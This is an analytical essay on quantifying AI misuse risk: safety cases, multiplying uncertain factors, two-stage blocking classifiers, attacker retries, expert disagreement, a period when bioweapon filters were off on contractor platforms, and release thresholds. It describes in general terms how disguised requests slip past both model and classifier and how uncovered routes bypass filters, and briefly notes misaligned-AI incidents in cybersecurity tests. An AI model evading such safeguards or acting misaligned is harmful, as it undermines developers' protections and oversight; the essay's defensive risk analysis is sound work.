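Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precise estimates. Assessors place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, each spanning orders of magnitude, and read the risk level from a ten-level matrix. To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it.

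Bands suit factors that people know only to within a power of ten, and experts can agree on a band more easily than on a number. However, if each of the three probabilities could be anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could be anywhere in a thousandfold range. An assessor who multiplies the three midpoints and reports one band hides this wider range.

A safety case instead starts from the conclusion that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and supports it with a structured argument and evidence for each claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would do. Effort is a useful measure because a barrier that takes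 a month to get past may stop most people even if nearly everyone who persists succeeds.

*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also combines evidence about threats with evidence about safeguards to estimate overall risk. A conclusion that needs every claim to be true can be less certain than any of them. If ten claims are independent and each is 95% certain, the probability that all are true is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. If the claims tend to fail together, the probability that all are true could be as high as 95%, so the answer depends heavily on how closely the claims are related, which the separate percentages don't show.

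The 40% is the chance that the argument has a flaw. The chance of harm may be much smaller, because a false claim doesn't necessarily lead to disaster.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

The corrected harm rate in the running example has a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.3%, a ninefold range. The share of dangerous requests in traffic is uncertain by a factor of 100. The range for their product is narrower than the 900-fold range from multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together, because independent errors rarely reach their extremes at the same time.

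If both factors have lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, the widths combine like the sides of a right triangle:

(log of the combined range)² = (log 9)² + (log 100)²

With natural logarithms, this is 4.8 + 21.2 = 26.0. The square root is 5.1, which corresponds to a range of about 160-fold. (The lognormal shape is only a rough fit for the harm rate, whose interval is symmetrical around 3.5%.)

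| Change | Combined 95% range |
|---|---|
| None | 164-fold |
| Harm rate known to within a threefold range | 114-fold |
| Harm rate known exactly | 100-fold |
| Share of dangerous requests known to within a tenfold range | 24-fold |

A perfect judge would therefore narrow the estimate's range only from 164-fold to 100-fold, while a rough study of the traffic could narrow it to 24-fold. Adding a third factor with a 100-fold range, such as the chance that a harmful response leads to an attack, widens the total range to about 970-fold, or about 670-fold with a perfect judge.

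These figures assume the two factors are independent. If people turn to the model more often when it is easier to break, high values of the two factors go together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the 164-fold range widens to about 410-fold.

The expected harm is also larger than the median estimate, because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. The mean is 2.3 times the median with a 164-fold range, and 4.7 times with a 970-fold range. Multiplying the best guesses for each factor therefore gives a figure well below the expected harm, which is one reason SaferAI simulates the whole distribution.

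### Blocking classifiers and repeated tries

Many developers run a second safeguard, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or responses before the user sees an answer. The product must then also be multiplied by the classifier's miss rate. If the model gives a harmful response to 3.5% of dangerous requests and the classifier misses 5% of them, 0.175% of dangerous requests seem to get through.

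This is right only if the classifier's misses have nothing to do with the model's own failures. Both systems may fail on the same requests, because a disguise that hides the purpose of a request from one can hide it from the other. Suppose attackers send two kinds of request:

| | Plain | Well disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests | 90% | 10% |
| Model gives a harmful response | 0% | 35% |
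| Classifier misses | 1% | 41% |

The average rate of harmful responses is still 3.5%, and the classifier's average miss rate is still 5%. All the harmful responses come from disguised requests, where the classifier misses 41%. Harmful responses therefore get through on 1.4% of requests, eight times the product of the two averages. A team should measure the miss rate on harmful responses the model has given, not on a general set of dangerous text.

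Retries change the comparison. In the next table, the middle column assumes that each try independently has a 0.175% chance. The last column assumes that a tenth of attackers always use good disguises and the rest never do.

| Tries per attacker | Attackers who succeed, same chance for all | Attackers who succeed, two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 16% | 10% |
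| 1,000 | 83% | 10% |

Shared weaknesses make early success more likely, but they also mean that most attackers never succeed, however long they try. If someone publishes a disguise that works, the other 90% can copy it, and that protection disappears. Limiting the number of tries, for instance by closing accounts after several blocked requests, helps most when attackers need many tries to succeed.

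Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives rates for a real two-stage system, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Such a system catches a dangerous exchange only if both stages flag it. If each stage catches 95% and their errors are independent, the pair catches only about 90%, so the first stage has to be very sensitive and can raise many false alarms.

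The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 50 requests in 100,000. A flag rate like this doesn't show how many of the refusals were justified, but it does limit how many dangerous requests the system can have stopped. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous in the way the classifier covers, 100,000 requests would include 100 dangerous ones, and the system could have stopped at most 50 of them.

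Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the system over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the discovery rate runs from about one in 7.8 million to one in 36,000 per attempt. This rate measures how hard it is to find a weakness. Someone who has found one may be able to use it repeatedly, so the rate shouldn't be read as the classifier's miss rate. In a risk model, it fits better as a measure of effort, like the one in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

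Developers also change their classifiers after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining one to block far fewer harmless biology questions. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally responds to harmful content, but a risk model needs a more precise measure than "generally". If a change raised the miss rate from 1% to 2%, the classifier would still catch nearly all harmful responses, but twice as many would get through.

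### Whether to give a single probability

Most of the factors in these models have little or no data behind them, so experts estimate them. For the largest risks, their estimates differ widely. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%.

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines that we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The sides we have seen suggest a 1/3 probability of rolling a star, but the true probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on how many of the unseen sides have stars. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against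 it from 1.

An expert could report three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn gets a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so very different states of knowledge can give the same result:

| For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
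|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The two groups' written arguments suggest that they differed about the evidence. But nobody asked them how much evidence they saw for catastrophe, and they might have agreed on that despite their 250-fold disagreement. Both groups might put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005, with the sceptics seeing strong evidence against it and the concerned group seeing very little either way.

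The probability in the second row depends on how one divides the ignorance. Lohn's formula divides it in the same proportion as the evidence, one part to three. Splitting it evenly would give a probability of about 50%. When ignorance is this large, the choice of split affects the result more than the evidence does, much as a prior does when data are scarce.

Combining experts' estimates raises the same problem. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, since both have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainders represent evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Anyone who combines the experts' numbers without asking what the remainders mean is unknowingly choosing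 between these answers.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

This is compatible with much of SaferAI's work. Lohn thinks cyberattacks are common enough for probability to work reasonably well, and SaferAI's experts give ranges as well as best guesses. They disagree more about how to use those ranges. SaferAI fits a smooth distribution to each range so that a computer can multiply them, but Lohn objects that evidence rarely justifies the distribution's shape. His objection is strongest for attacks that have never happened, because the shape of the upper tail can determine most of the expected harm.

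### A route that the risk model left out

All these methods describe uncertainty inside a model of risk, but the model itself can be wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated several catastrophic risks from its AI. The company revised one of those ratings in its August *Risk Report* (2026) after finding a gap in its filters against biological weapons.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews could not reveal the problem.

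Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's sensitivity. If it catches 90% of such conversations, the chance that it would have missed two cases of real misuse is only 1%. If it catches 20%, the chance that it would have missed all of 13 cases is about 5%.

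Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low". The February analysis had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic added that discovering the gap made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

Dangerous requests that bypass a classifier can outnumber the ones it misses. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the dangerous requests it screens, and 2% of all dangerous requests arrive by a route it doesn't cover. About 3% then get through, three times the measured miss rate. Testing only the covered routes would not reveal this, and if attackers learn of the gap, far more than 2% of dangerous requests will arrive through it.

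An analyst can make a rough allowance for such errors. If a risk model puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that it omits a route with a risk of one in 1,000, the overall chance is about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possible omission. The 1% is a guess, though a developer could base it on how often past reviews have found gaps.

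The size of a revision from "very low" to "low" is hard to judge because, as the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out, the terms have no strict definition. The conclusion is therefore partly a matter of impression. The August report also raised the rating for harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", for a different reason: recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it raised the rating because it was less certain. A probability range would have shown whether the middle of the estimate had moved or only its upper end.

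METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned another "very low" rating in the February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI that automates research.

### From a probability to a release decision

A probability of harm doesn't by itself settle whether to release a model. The developer also has to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and holding back a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, releasing it has the lower expected loss when:

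p ÷ (1 − p) < loss from holding back a safe model ÷ loss from releasing an unsafe one

The table applies this to a model whose probability of being unsafe could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from holding back a safe one.

| Loss ratio | Release if p is below | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Release |
| 100 | 1.0% | Depends on where p lies in the range |
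| 1,000 | 0.1% | Hold back |

In the top and bottom rows, the developer doesn't need a more precise probability. People who disagree about such a release probably disagree about the losses, and more red teaming won't resolve that.

In the middle row, the developer has to choose a rule. A developer who puts a distribution on p can use its mean, because the expected loss depends only on the mean. A more cautious developer can use the top of the range. But where ignorance dominates, as in the case with a Plausibility of 99.7%, using the top of the range would block almost every release, and using the bottom would allow almost any.

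When the estimate is an amount of harm rather than a probability, using the median can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the median estimate of the harm from a release is $10 million, with the 164-fold range from the earlier example. The mean is then about $23 million. If delay would cost $15 million, someone using the median would choose to release, even though the mean harm is greater than the cost of delay.

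The loss from releasing a model also depends on what the release is compared with. If a rival already offers an equally capable and less protected model, the added harm from releasing another may be small. Anthropic's August report covers both the total risk and this marginal risk. But if every developer relies on the marginal argument, each release can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

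Regulators could instead set a fixed limit, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues propose similar limits for AI, such as a maximum probability that annual cyber losses exceed a certain sum. A limit on total risk has to be divided among scenarios, because each risk model covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

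With a limit of this kind, the width of the estimate matters as well as its mean. If the median annual loss is $100 million and the range is 164-fold, the chance of losing more than $1 billion is about 3.8%. With the same median, a perfect judge would reduce the range to 100-fold and the chance to 2.5%. A perfect judge would be worth paying for if the limit were 3%, but would not change the decision if the limit were 1% or 5%.
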